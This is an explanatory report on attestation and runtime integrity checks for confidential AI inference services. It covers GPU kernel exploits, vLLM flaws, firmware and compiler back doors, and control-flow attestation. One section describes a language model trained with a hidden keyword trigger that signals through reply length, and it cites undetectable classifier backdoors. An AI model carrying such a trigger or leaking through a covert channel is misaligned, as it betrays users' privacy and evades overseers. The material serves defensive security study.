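### When an approved GPU kernel runs an attacker's code

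A user may know which machine code the service copied to the GPU and still be wrong about what the GPU executes. Developers usually write GPU kernels in languages based on C and C++, which do not stop a program from writing past the end of an array. Attackers have long used these errors, called buffer overflows, to take control of programs on CPUs. When one function calls another, the program may store the return address, where it should continue after the call, in the same area of memory as the function's arrays. If an attacker uses an overflow to replace the return address, the program continues wherever the attacker chooses.

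Most CPU systems never let a page of memory be both writable and executable at once, so an attacker who writes instructions into an array cannot run them. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that NVIDIA GPUs lack this protection. The GPU's page tables, which describe each page of its memory, have no bit for execute permission. They have a read-only bit, but it was never set, even for pages that held code. A GPU kernel could therefore execute data and overwrite code.

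Guo and colleagues attacked an image-recognition service that ran in a virtual machine with a server GPU. They played the part of a remote user who can do nothing except send requests. They had added a faulty function to the service, which copied numbers into an array with room for 64 of them and did not check how many there were. The number depended on the size of the user's image. The attack went as follows:

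1. The attacker sends an oversized image whose data contains machine code.
2. The faulty function copies the data into its array and past the end, so that the array's own address replaces the return address.
3. When the function finishes, the GPU executes the machine code in the array. This code overwrites some of the model's weights in GPU memory.
4. The service keeps the weights in memory between requests, so it gives later users answers from the damaged model.

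A second version of the attack needed no new machine code. It used return-oriented programming, in which the attacker strings together fragments of code that are already in memory. Every CUDA program loads part of an NVIDIA library onto the GPU, and Guo and colleagues found 52 usable fragments in it. Seven of them could corrupt memory. This version let the attacker choose where to write but not what to write, so it usually did less damage. The table shows the accuracy of four models after each attack had changed all the weights in the first layer:

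| Model | Before the attack | After injected code | After return-oriented programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 9.66% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 44.35% | 65.33% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.64% | 0.09% | 88.54% |

The test images for the first two models fall into ten classes, so an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing.

Neither attack would change a launch digest, the measurement records in the GPU's report or the hash of the model's file. The service could produce a new attestation report after the attack, and every value in it would still match. Even a new hash of the GPU kernels' code would match, because the attacker's instructions were in a data array or were fragments of the original code.

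The experiment shows the consequences of a memory error in a GPU kernel, but not how common such errors are. Guo and colleagues found no overflow in the AI frameworks themselves, so they added one. They assumed that the attacker knew where the weights were in memory. They also used NVIDIA's system for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, which places code at predictable addresses. The compiler stores return addresses next to arrays only in some functions, such as those with many local variables, and almost never in NVIDIA's optimised mathematics libraries.

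The tests covered four generations of GPUs, from Volta to Ada Lovelace, but not Hopper, which Private Processing uses. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, wrote in 2026 that the company's GPU memory has no execute-permission bit, and they made no exception for newer chips. Confidential computing would not block such an attack. It protects GPU memory from the host, but the malicious image arrives as a normal request that the virtual machine decrypts and passes on.

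Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, studied attacks that reuse existing code on NVIDIA GPUs and concluded that GPUs urgently need better protection. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CuSafe*, write that memory corruption increasingly affects machine-learning software, and present a tool that detects it on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. They measured an average slowdown of 13% across 44 programs, including two Llama models. If a service built such checks into its measured software, a matching hash would at least show that they were present.

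### What SAGE and Honeycomb verify

Researchers have proposed stronger checks on GPU kernels at load time. SAGE, the system by Ivanov and colleagues, measures a GPU kernel on the GPU itself, immediately before it runs. It works on the A100, the generation before the H100, and needs no secret key in the GPU, so it has no GPU key that an attacker could extract. The verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the same computer and begins by copying a verification function to the GPU. The procedure then has four steps:

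1. The verifier sends unpredictable numbers to the GPU's processors.
2. The verification function computes a checksum of its own code, starting from those numbers, while the verifier measures how long it takes.
3. The verifier computes the same checksum. It accepts the GPU's answer only if it is correct and arrives within the expected time.
4. The verification function, which the verifier now trusts, hashes the user's GPU kernel, agrees on an encryption key with the verifier and starts the GPU kernel.

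The time limit is needed because an altered function could keep a copy of the original code and compute the checksum from that. This would take extra instructions, and SAGE is designed to leave the GPU no spare capacity to run them without a delay. The function occupies all the GPU's processors and as many registers (its fastest storage) as it can. An attacker who needs more registers has to use slower memory, where an access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4.

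This works only if nobody can write a faster version of the function, because an attacker could use the time saved to tamper. The verifier must also know the GPU's exact model and clock speed. SAGE trusts the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime, although both run outside the enclave, on a computer the attacker is assumed to control. Ivanov and colleagues leave moving them into the enclave to future work.

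SAGE would detect a GPU kernel that somebody altered before it started. As Lindenmeier and colleagues point out, it would not detect one that an attacker hijacks later, which is why their system traces the GPU's execution. Guo's faulty function would pass SAGE's check because it is the code that the service's developers meant to load. The verifier also cannot determine from SAGE's hash whether a JIT compiler translated the source correctly.

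Honeycomb, by Mai and colleagues, avoids trusting the compiler. Its validator reads the machine code of each GPU kernel and tries to prove that every instruction that uses memory stays within permitted regions. It needs no reference value, so it could accept JIT-compiled code that nobody has seen before. For a GPU kernel that fills an array with four-byte numbers, the proof might rest on a formula such as

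```
address = start + 4 × i,   for i from 0 to n − 1
```

If the addresses for i = 0 and i = n − 1 are both in a permitted region, so are all the addresses between them. Real GPU kernels tend to have regular patterns like this, because irregular ones run slowly. If the validator cannot complete a proof, the developer adds a check that runs with the GPU kernel. A monitor in the confidential VM then allows only validated GPU kernels to start.

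Mai and colleagues built a prototype for an AMD graphics card and tested it on 23 applications. The language model BERT needed no added checks, and BERT and a small GPT model each took about 2% longer to run than usual.

Honeycomb is mainly meant to keep applications that share a GPU from reading or changing one another's data. Its proofs therefore concern large regions of memory, not individual arrays. Suppose an application's private region runs from address 0 to 9,999, with an array of user input at 1,000 to 1,255 and the model's weights from 2,000 onwards. An instruction meant to write to the input array could overwrite the weights at address 2,000, and the validator would accept it because that address is also in the region that the application may change.

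## Why does a matching hash not show that the software is correct or honest?

Honeycomb's validator can establish something about a GPU kernel's behaviour because it works out what each instruction does. A hash function only mixes the program's bytes together as numbers. If a programmer changes one comparison in a login program from "equal" to "not equal", the program accepts every wrong password and its hash changes completely. Correcting the spelling of an error message changes the hash just as completely, and nobody can tell from the two new hashes which change was harmless.

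Any belief about what the software does therefore needs another source. People may read the code, test it, prove something about it mathematically or rely on its publisher's reputation. A matching hash then lets them apply that belief to a machine they cannot inspect. Let q be the probability that the approved software protects messages, u the probability that some other software would, and r the probability that the machine runs the approved software. Then

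```
P(messages protected) = r × q + (1 − r) × u
```

Let r be the probability that the system is running the expected software, q the probability that this software is correct and honest, and u the probability that whatever else might be running is correct and honest. A valid attestation raises r almost to 1. If q is 0.9, u is 0.2 and r was 0.5, the overall probability that the running software is correct and honest rises from 0.55 to almost 0.9. Attestation cannot raise it above q, which depends on how good the expected software is and how well people have examined it. If nobody has examined it, q may be no higher than u, in which case the match adds no confidence that the running software is correct or honest.

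Much of the outside evidence about Private Processing comes from two audits in early 2025, one by Trail of Bits and one by NCC Group (2025), which spent 115 person-days on the system's message summaries. The audits' conclusions apply to the versions the firms examined. Meta produces one new base image a week, and so about 50 new launch digests a year. A match with one of these does not show that either firm has seen the image, so somebody has to examine what changed.

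### Approved software with a security hole

Honestly published software can have serious flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry from February 2026 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes one in vLLM, the program that runs Private Processing's models. An attacker could exploit it in three steps:

1. The attacker sends vLLM an invalid image. The library that reads images reports an error, and vLLM returns the error message, which includes an address in the server's memory.
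2. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses, so that attackers don't know where to aim. The leaked address reduces the possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8.
3. The attacker exploits a buffer overflow in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images, and can then run code on the server.

The flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. It matters only to services that pass users' images to vLLM.

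Like the attacks on GPU kernels, this attack would not change any measurement in a confidential VM. The attacker's code would run inside the TEE, where users' messages are readable. Meta acknowledges that each of its VMs serves several users, so a compromised service could expose other people's messages. Meta runs services in restricted containers with few network routes out of the VM, which makes it harder to get stolen messages out but does not prevent the break-in.

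Version 0.14.1 fixed the image flaw but still had two others, either of which could mislead a careful reviewer. vLLM has a setting meant to stop it from running program files supplied with a model. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, two of vLLM's own files overrode this setting when they loaded parts of a model. A verifier could have confirmed from the measured configuration that the server was set not to run such files, but the server could still have run them.

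The other flaw, in NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), concerns a security check written as an assertion, a kind of statement that Python skips in its optimised mode. Anyone who reads the source code will see the check, but whoever sets the environment variable PYTHONOPTIMIZE turns it off. Both flaws require the server to load a malicious model. They would therefore suit a dishonest operator, who chooses the model, better than an outsider. The table shows which versions have which flaws:

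| vLLM version | Image flaw | Overridden setting | Skipped check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.14.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.18.0 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.22.0 | No | No | No |

A verifier that approved each repair as it came out would have approved a flawed version at least twice.

### When an approved hash becomes a liability

When a flaw becomes public in approved software that had no known problems, the hash, log entry and signatures stay the same, but attackers now know how to break in. Attestation can help them, because a client that connects receives evidence of exactly which version the machine runs. If the publisher has released the image, attackers can practise on an identical copy.

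A dishonest operator could also keep using the flawed version on purpose. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp app set no time limit on log proofs, so the app would have kept accepting an old image after researchers published a flaw in it (TOB-WAPI-21). Log entries now expire, and Meta can revoke them.

Sometimes a flaw has no fix, so there is no better version to approve. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described an unpatched flaw in LMCache, an add-on to vLLM. Attackers can exploit it without logging in if the operator has made one of LMCache's servers reachable over a network. Meta says that when a flaw has no patch, it assesses the effect on its guarantees and may consider turning Private Processing off.

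Meta also knew of a low-severity flaw in its version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and was still using that version at the end of the audit (TOB-WAPI-24). It told the auditors that the latest version was significantly slower and that it saw no concrete way to exploit the flaw. That may be a sensible decision, but a user cannot learn of it by checking the hash.

The time between approval and exploitation is getting shorter. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days, so attackers often strike before a patch exists. The estimate covers all kinds of software. The average was already negative in 2024, so the AI agents of 2026 cannot explain most of the fall.

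*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from an investment firm, describes a newer attack, which began at the end of August 2026. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management server used by schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first organisation in under four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organisations in all.

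Attackers may not need a public description of a flaw. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found one from a rough idea of what it was about, before the patch was public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looked at statistics and found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

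Some evidence points the other way. In July 2026, a month before the attack on the print servers, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a researcher's view that AI was, for the time being, helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1% figure is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows in advance which flaws will be exploited, and AI also speeds up attacks on flaws that people found.

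If a new Private Processing image contains a security fix that is still confidential, Meta may delay releasing the image to researchers, typically for up to 90 days. The delay helps prevent attackers from comparing the new image with the old one and working out the flaw. But log entries for the base image last only weeks, so an image could enter service, handle messages and expire before any outside researcher was allowed to see it. Trail of Bits recommended that an independent reviewer under contract examine the changes in such cases and publish the result.

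### A hash check that compares only four bytes

Flaws can also be deliberate. In the audit, Trail of Bits described how an insider could plant one in the firmware that starts the virtual machine (finding TOB-WAPI-18, high severity). At the time, someone at Meta compiled this firmware by hand, and the deployment software fetched the result from internal storage.

The launch digest covers the firmware directly. It covers the operating-system kernel and the initial RAM disk through their expected hashes, which the firmware compares with the files it receives from the host. The scenario exploits this comparison:

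1. A developer replaces the firmware with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash.
2. The developer includes it in a legitimate update. Meta approves the new launch digest and publishes it in Cloudflare's log.
3. The developer builds a malicious initial RAM disk that gives its user full administrator rights, and keeps varying it until the first 4 bytes of its hash match those of the genuine one.
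4. The developer starts a virtual machine with the malicious RAM disk. The firmware accepts it, and phones see the approved launch digest and send their messages.

Four bytes are 32 bits, so each variation has one chance in 2^32 of matching. The developer therefore needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which would take about seven minutes on a computer that makes 10 million attempts a second. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2^256 attempts, or more than 10^62 years at the same speed.

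In this scenario, AMD's processor correctly hashes the altered firmware, and the log records that hash as intended. The measurements are all accurate, but the firmware that runs is malicious.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the change, because the altered firmware accepts the genuine RAM disk and accepts a randomly altered one only about once in 4.3 billion times. To expose the change, a tester would have to keep the first 4 bytes of the expected hash, change a later byte and see whether the firmware still accepted the RAM disk.

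The auditors applied a standard they called "eventual transparency", under which the system may contain malicious code as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. The original build process failed even this standard because, in their judgement, a single engineer could have added malicious code that nobody, including Meta's own security engineers, was likely ever to find.

Meta has since automated its builds. Each program in the image now comes from source code with a recorded history or must match a recorded checksum, so one developer can no longer easily swap a file unnoticed. Outsiders can't check this themselves without reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same bytes and therefore the same hash. The auditors rated the finding partially resolved because the images are not fully reproducible, and in April 2026 Trail of Bits wrote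 that full reproducibility remained challenging.

### Why reading the source code may not be enough

A reproducible build connects a hash to source code, but the connection depends on the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes how to hide a back door in Unix's login program:

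1. Change the source code of the C compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. Compile the altered source once, and install the resulting compiler.
4. Restore the original source code. From now on, anyone who compiles it with the installed compiler gets another compiler with both changes.

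The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every newly compiled login program still has the back door. Cox (2023) revisited the attack in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, forty years after the lecture.

Reviewers of a confidential VM could be misled in the same way. If they read all the source code, compiled it with a compromised compiler and got the published hash, they would conclude that the image was safe, but they would only have reproduced the back door. The problem also affects services that compile GPU kernels as they run. Even if the compiler is measured and the source is trustworthy, the compiled code can be trusted only if somebody has established that the compiler's machine code is sound.

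Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. This is true of source code alone, but Wheeler (2009) developed a way to test the compiler, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the suspect compiler and T is a different one, from another publisher:

```
stage 1 = the compiler that T produces from A's source code
stage 2 = the compiler that stage 1 produces from A's source code
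```

Stage 1 has different machine code from A because T and A generate code differently. But if both compilers work correctly, stage 1 behaves as A's source code specifies, so it should translate any program exactly as an untampered A would. Stage 2 should therefore be byte-for-byte identical to the compiler that A produces from its own source. If the two differ, A may contain something that its source does not. The test does not work if T has the same back door or if compilation is not reproducible. It also checks only the compiler, and Thompson pointed out that the same trick could work in an assembler or in a processor's microcode.

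The insider in the four-byte scenario would not have needed such an elaborate method. Outsiders had no source code, so they could not reproduce the firmware and had nothing to compare it with.

### A model with a hidden trigger

A language model's weights are harder to review than a program, because no source code specifies what the model will do. A digest shows which weights the service loaded, but not whether somebody trained the model to behave differently when a certain word appears.

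In finding TOB-WAPI-16, Trail of Bits described how such a model could leak information from Private Processing. Engineers at Meta could train the model to make its reply much longer whenever a request contains a keyword from a list, by adding zero-width characters that are invisible on the user's screen. The engineers could not read the encrypted replies, but they could see the size of each one as it left the virtual machine, and so learn which requests contained a keyword. The model's weights would still have a correct digest and a valid log entry.

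One unusual reply length reveals only whether a keyword was present. A model that could choose among 16 distinguishable lengths could send four bits per reply, enough to indicate which of 15 keywords it had found, or that it had found none.

The auditors rated the finding as low severity and suggested padding the replies with a scheme such as Padmé, which rounds lengths up so that similar messages become the same size. Padmé would pad replies of 1,000 and 1,010 bytes to 1,024 bytes each. But it would pad a reply of 5,000 bytes to 5,120, so an observer could still recognise the much longer replies in the auditors' scenario. Their longer-term suggestions, a strict maximum length and random padding, would help more. Giving every reply the same length would stop reply length from revealing anything, but would mean sending a lot of useless data.

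Meta left the finding unresolved, replying that a sophisticated attack would leak minimal information about unidentified users. That answer is now weaker, at least for some features. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, once the app has connected through the relay and the system has chosen a virtual machine, a request may now go directly to that machine, and Meta may then see the user's internet address. An engineer who saw both the address and the length of the reply could connect a keyword to a household or an office.

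Meta keeps the weights private, so the public cannot search them for triggers. The auditors understood that security reviewers under contract could examine the weights, but even reviewers with full access would have difficulty finding a trigger. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 1.25 × 10^14 possible sequences, and a reviewer testing 1,000 a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all.

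Reviewers can study the model's internal calculations as well as test it, but testing has limits. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone can plant a back door in a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that testing cannot find. The trigger is in effect a digital signature hidden in the input, so without the secret key, a tester who can only submit inputs and look at outputs has no feasible way to find an input that activates the back door.

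A digest is more useful if the weights are public. If a service says it runs an unmodified open-weight model, and the digest matches the publisher's files, the operator has not trained a trigger into the model. Users still have to trust the publisher, but many other people use the same files and might notice something odd.

### What knowing the software's identity is good for

Defenders of attestation can accept all of this and still argue that it is useful to know which software is running. Without attestation, an operator could serve altered software to one person for an hour, then delete it and deny having used it. In Private Processing, the operator would first have to log the altered version's hash with Cloudflare, and the anonymous routing would make it difficult to steer a chosen person to that version. Meta's stated principle is that an attempt to weaken the protection must either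 make the system fail without receiving data or become publicly discoverable.

The log also prevents Meta from later passing off a harmless image as one it ran earlier. If researchers suspect a version that handled messages in June, for example, a substitute's hash would not match the log entry for that version. The same applies to the contents of private model files, although Meta's method of hashing directories would not detect renamed files. A court or regulator could demand the weights and use the log to check that they were the right ones.

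Users can also keep evidence, because WhatsApp lets them export reports of their use of Private Processing. These reports include the data sent, the response, AMD's signed attestation report and Cloudflare's dated signature. A user who received a suspicious answer could give an investigator signed evidence of which software produced it. But the reports are off by default, so a user who turns them on only after something goes wrong may have no record of the event.

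This defence is strong against an operator that wants to run different software for different people, but weaker against a single version that treats people differently. In the TOB-WAPI-16 scenario, everybody gets the same model with the same digest, but only people whose messages contain a keyword set off the signal. If the keyword is somebody's name or an unusual project title, the operator has singled out a person or a group without serving them a different version.

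Accountability also depends on somebody finding the misbehaviour. Trail of Bits called for public tools that automatically collect, check and archive everything in the logs, because researchers cannot investigate an image that nobody kept. AI may make discovery more likely. *Breaking LiteLLM* (Shriki, September 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search the code of LiteLLM, a popular gateway to language models. They found a way past its authentication and another flaw that let a logged-in user run code with full administrator rights. Reviewers could apply similar tools to each weekly image, although compiled programs are harder to analyse than the open source code Wiz searched.

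If reviewers found a four-byte comparison in the firmware, the log would show when Meta published it, but not who wrote it or why. The auditors recommended that two engineers from separate teams approve every new digest and that Meta keep the build records permanently. Those records could identify the developer, who could still say it was a mistake.

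## Can evidence be gathered while the program runs?

Code reviews and build records describe software before it starts. An attack on a running program, such as the one on vLLM's image decoder, leaves the hash unchanged but still has to alter something, such as a pointer, a return address or the order in which instructions run. Researchers mainly look for such changes by checking a running program's memory against rules, or by recording the path the program takes through its code and comparing it with the paths the code permits. The second method is called control-flow attestation.

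### Inspecting a running operating-system kernel

An operating-system kernel's memory changes constantly, so a healthy kernel has no single correct hash. Most modern systems rewrite some of their own code as it starts, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Foundational Security*. But certain values should stay the same. For example, Linux keeps pointers for each open file to the functions that read, write or delete it. An attacker who has broken into the kernel can insert malicious code and redirect the "delete" pointer to it. The malicious code then runs when somebody deletes the file, even though the original code is intact.

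An inspection tool finds the altered pointer in four steps:

1. Analysts study the source code and list the data structures that attackers would want to corrupt.
2. They measure a system in a known good state to learn the expected values.
3. On the running system, the tool follows the links from one data structure to the next and records the listed values.
4. The verifier checks these values against rules, for instance that every "delete" pointer leads to an expected function.

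The verifier doesn't need to know how the attacker got in, so this method can expose attacks that nobody has seen before.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the US National Security Agency developed one such tool, the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM). Pendergrass and McGill (2013) claim in *LKIM* that this kind of measurement can establish that running software is still consistent with its static definition, but not that the software is free of exploitable flaws.

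Ordinary applications need their own rules. In *MSRR*, Gevargizian wrote two for a chess program, requiring the board to be in a valid state and each move to be legal. Someone who knows the program well has to work out such rules, and a small change in the next release can break the tool that checks them. Gevargizian believes that this effort prevents widespread adoption, and built a general-purpose measuring tool and a program that generates some rules automatically. Private Processing would need a lot of this work, because someone would have to recheck the rules for each weekly image.

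### Layered attestation of a message gateway

Inspecting a running program is no use if the attacker also controls the software that inspects it. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues worked on this problem in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (2026), using a cross-domain system, a computer that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs receive, rewrite, filter and export each message, and no message may skip a stage.

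The design combines LKIM with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) and SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts which programs can use which files:

| Measurer | What it measures | When |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, bootloader and start-up script | The next stage of start-up, ending with the policies for SELinux and IMA | At start-up |
| IMA | The gateway's programs and the attestation programs, including LKIM; it blocks any with the wrong hash | Whenever one starts |
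| LKIM | The running operating-system kernel, including IMA | At every attestation |
| Three small hashing programs | The SELinux policy, the gateway's configuration files and its program files | At every attestation, after LKIM |

The TPM then signs the results with a key that works only if the start-up registers hold the expected values.

LKIM runs first because the other measurements depend on the operating-system kernel. If it ran last, a corrupted kernel could present a genuine configuration file for hashing, put the malicious one back and then repair itself before LKIM inspected it. With LKIM first, the attacker would have to corrupt the kernel in the short time between its inspection and the later measurements.

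Thomas and colleagues ran the attestation every 60, 30 or 15 seconds. Each run took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM took 5.05. With attestation every 15 seconds, the gateway processed 82,956 requests in ten minutes, 1.3% fewer than without attestation. That is more than 2,000 requests every 15 seconds, so an attacker who entered and left between two runs could affect many messages. To limit the damage, the gateway starts new processes for every message. A malicious message may take over the process that handles it, but that process handles no other messages.

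In tests on a prototype with a software-emulated TPM, LKIM exposed a malicious module in the operating-system kernel at its next measurement, and IMA stopped altered gateway programs from starting. The researchers also demonstrated a weakness. LKIM gets its information from the kernel it inspects, and relies on IMA, which is part of that kernel, to ensure that the genuine LKIM starts. A corrupted kernel can turn IMA off, and the attacker can then replace LKIM with a dummy that always reports a healthy system.

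The researchers therefore excluded attackers who tailor their methods to the attestation system, and those who can tamper with the firmware or time a very fast corruption to coincide with an attestation. A formal analysis found no successful attack within these limits. Excluding tailored attacks is the hardest limit to accept, because anyone who knows that a valuable target uses LKIM has a reason to study LKIM.

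Thomas and colleagues conclude that designers can build trustworthy attestation from ordinary components with negligible loss of performance, if they combine the components carefully. They recommend running a new version of LKIM in a separate virtual machine, where the operating-system kernel cannot supply it with false data. They also recommend that Linux report to the TPM which kind of program sent a command, so that only the attestation software can have evidence signed. *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, a 2025 slide deck on the same project, lists the interval between measurements among the questions for further work.

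A confidential VM needs this kind of inspection as much as any other computer, because memory encryption keeps the hypervisor out but doesn't protect Linux inside the VM from malicious input. Thomas and colleagues outline, but have not built, a version of LKIM for AMD's SEV-SNP, which divides a virtual machine into up to four privilege levels. LKIM would run at a level where it could read the operating-system kernel's memory but not change it, and the kernel would have no access to LKIM's memory.

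An AI service would have trouble copying the gateway's other defence, which is to start a new process for every message. That takes the gateway a fraction of a second, but in Red Hat's test a small language model took over a minute to start, even with its GPU kernels already compiled. Model servers therefore run for a long time and handle requests from many people, so they need the kind of application rules that Gevargizian found laborious to write.

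### Recording a program's path

Control-flow attestation needs fewer rules for each program, because software can work out most of the permitted paths from the code. Abera, Asokan and colleagues developed it for small devices in *C-FLAT* (2016). They represent a program as a control-flow graph, where each node is a block of instructions that run in sequence and each edge is a permitted jump from one block to another.

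Suppose a program has four blocks. Block A checks whether the user has special rights, B performs a privileged operation, C performs an ordinary one, and D finishes. The graph permits two paths, A → B → D and A → C → D. Block C also has a buffer overflow, which lets an attacker overwrite a return address and jump from C to B. C-FLAT detects this as follows:

1. Before the device is in use, the verifier computes a hash for each permitted path and stores the results.
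2. The verifier asks the device to run the program and sends it a random number.
3. The device runs a modified copy of the program, in which every branch first passes control to a tracer. The tracer reports the branch to a measurement engine in a TEE.
4. The engine extends a hash with the identity of the block that has just finished.
5. At the end, the engine signs the final hash together with the random number, and the verifier looks up the hash.

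The three paths give different results:

```
ordinary path:    H(H(H(0, A), C), D)
privileged path:  H(H(H(0, A), B), D)
hijacked path:    H(H(H(H(0, A), C), B), D)
```

The verifier has stored the first two hashes but not the third, so it detects the attack. A hash of the program's file would have matched, because the attacker used only the original code.

The attacker could instead change the variable that records the user's rights. The program would then take the path A → B → D, which has a valid hash. The verifier could detect that the privileged operation had run, but it would need information from another source to determine that this user had no right to run it.

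Loops complicate the scheme because each number of repetitions would give a different hash. C-FLAT therefore hashes each path through a loop separately and reports how many times the program took it. Abera and colleagues tested this on the software of a medical syringe pump, which has about 13,000 instructions. One of their attacks changed the variable for the amount of fluid without causing any forbidden jump. The attack could still be detected from the number of repetitions, because the pump repeats a loop in proportion to the amount it dispenses. Attestation added 1.2 seconds to a dose of half a millilitre, which such a pump might take an hour to deliver.

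### ScaRR and larger programs

The number of paths can double with every branch. A program with 40 two-way branches in a row has 2^40 paths, or about 1.1 trillion, too many for a verifier to store. The verifier also can't practically reconstruct a long path from a single hash. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), most recent schemes therefore send the full log of branches. Some also interrupt the program to send it, because a compromised device might otherwise not send it.

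In 2019, Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues, in *ScaRR*, took a middle course for programs on cloud servers. They divide a path into short sections at checkpoints, such as the start of a thread, a call to the operating system or the top of a loop. Each measurement contains the two checkpoints and a hash of the branches between them. The server sends measurements in batches while the program runs, and the verifier makes three checks:

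- Each measurement must be on a list computed in advance.
- Each section must start at the checkpoint where the previous one ended.
- Each function must return to the place that called it.

The third check catches attacks in which every section is valid. Suppose a program calls the same function first at X and later at Y. An attacker changes the return address during the second call, so the function returns to the code after X and the program repeats everything between X and Y. The program normally makes this jump too, but only after the first call. The verifier detects the attack because it keeps its own record of unfinished calls, known as a shadow stack.

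Toffalini and colleagues report in their abstract that ScaRR verifies an average of 2 million control-flow events per second. In their evaluation, this figure counts measurements rather than events, and it ranges from 1.4 to 2.7 million. Each measurement contains at least one event, so the true event rate may be higher. Earlier systems verified at most about 30,000 events per second. The ScaRR test excluded network delays, but with suitable compression the verifier handled 1.6 million measurements per second over a network. The monitored computer produced roughly 250,000 to 400,000 measurements per second, so one verifier could keep up with several computers.

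ScaRR relies on the operating-system kernel to record the branches correctly, and its prototype needs the program's source code. It doesn't cover code that a program generates or loads while running.

### WarpGuard

C-FLAT and ScaRR follow only the CPU. In July 2026, Lindenmeier and colleagues extended the method to programs that also use a GPU, and knew of no earlier system that did so. Their system, WarpGuard, reports violations to a verifier, which decides what to do. A month earlier, Santos-Grueiro had published a different system, also called WarpGuard, that checks certain jumps on the GPU and blocks forbidden ones before they happen. This is control-flow integrity, which prevents attacks locally. *HPCCFA* (2026) distinguishes it from attestation, which lets somebody verify the path afterwards.

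Lindenmeier and colleagues distinguish five classes of attack:

| Class | What the attacker does | What should reveal it | Evidence from the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hijacks the program on the CPU | A jump outside the CPU program's graph | None: it collects the CPU's records but does not check them |
| B | Hijacks a GPU kernel while it runs | A jump outside the GPU kernel's graph | Detected in one demonstration |
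| C | Alters a GPU kernel before the CPU sends it to the GPU | A hash that is on no list | Argued but not tested |
| D | Substitutes another genuine GPU kernel | A known hash in the wrong place | Argued but not tested |
| E | Changes launch settings, such as the number of threads | Settings that the policy does not allow | Argued but not tested |

Class D attacks can be dangerous even though all the code is genuine. In the researchers' example, an attacker makes a robot run a different model in place of its obstacle detector, and the substitute reports "no obstacle" for most inputs. WarpGuard therefore has a policy for each place in the CPU program that launches a GPU kernel. The policy lists the hashes of the GPU kernels that may start there and their permitted settings.

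A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one would be too slow. NVIDIA's GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps, in which all active threads run the same instruction, so one thread can make a 16-byte record for the whole group. If a branch splits the group, the GPU runs each part in turn and one thread from each part makes a record, so the records cover every path.

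The researchers tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other embedded devices. They adapted the attack by Guo and colleagues to a GPU kernel that calls a function named sum1. A buffer overflow changed the function's return address so that the GPU ran another function, sum2, which added 10 to a value when the program should have added 1. The verifier recognized sum2 as part of the program but reported a violation because no permitted jump led there from the end of sum1. A run without the overflow passed.

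The prototype prints a list of launches for a person to inspect instead of automatically checking the launch policies for classes D and E. The defence against class C also needs work. The researchers describe its hash as covering each instruction's position and opcode (the part that names the operation) in one place, and all the instruction's bytes in another. If it covers only position and opcode, an attacker could change a number in an instruction without changing the hash. The prototype also uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash function not designed to resist deliberate collisions.

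Recording slowed the GPU programs considerably. The table shows how many times slower they ran when WarpGuard made a record at every block, and when it made one only at the start of each function on the GPU:

| Programs | Every block | Function starts only |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel, a set of general GPU programs | 2.4 to 128 times (mean 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times (mean 26.7) |
| Eight image models, run with NVIDIA's TensorRT | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |

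Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate. It may be moderate for a robot, since the image classifier ResNet-50 still handled 82 images per second with only function starts recorded. But even in the best image test, a data centre would need about twice as many GPUs to do the same work. Recording only function starts also makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection, because a jump into the middle of a function may leave no record.

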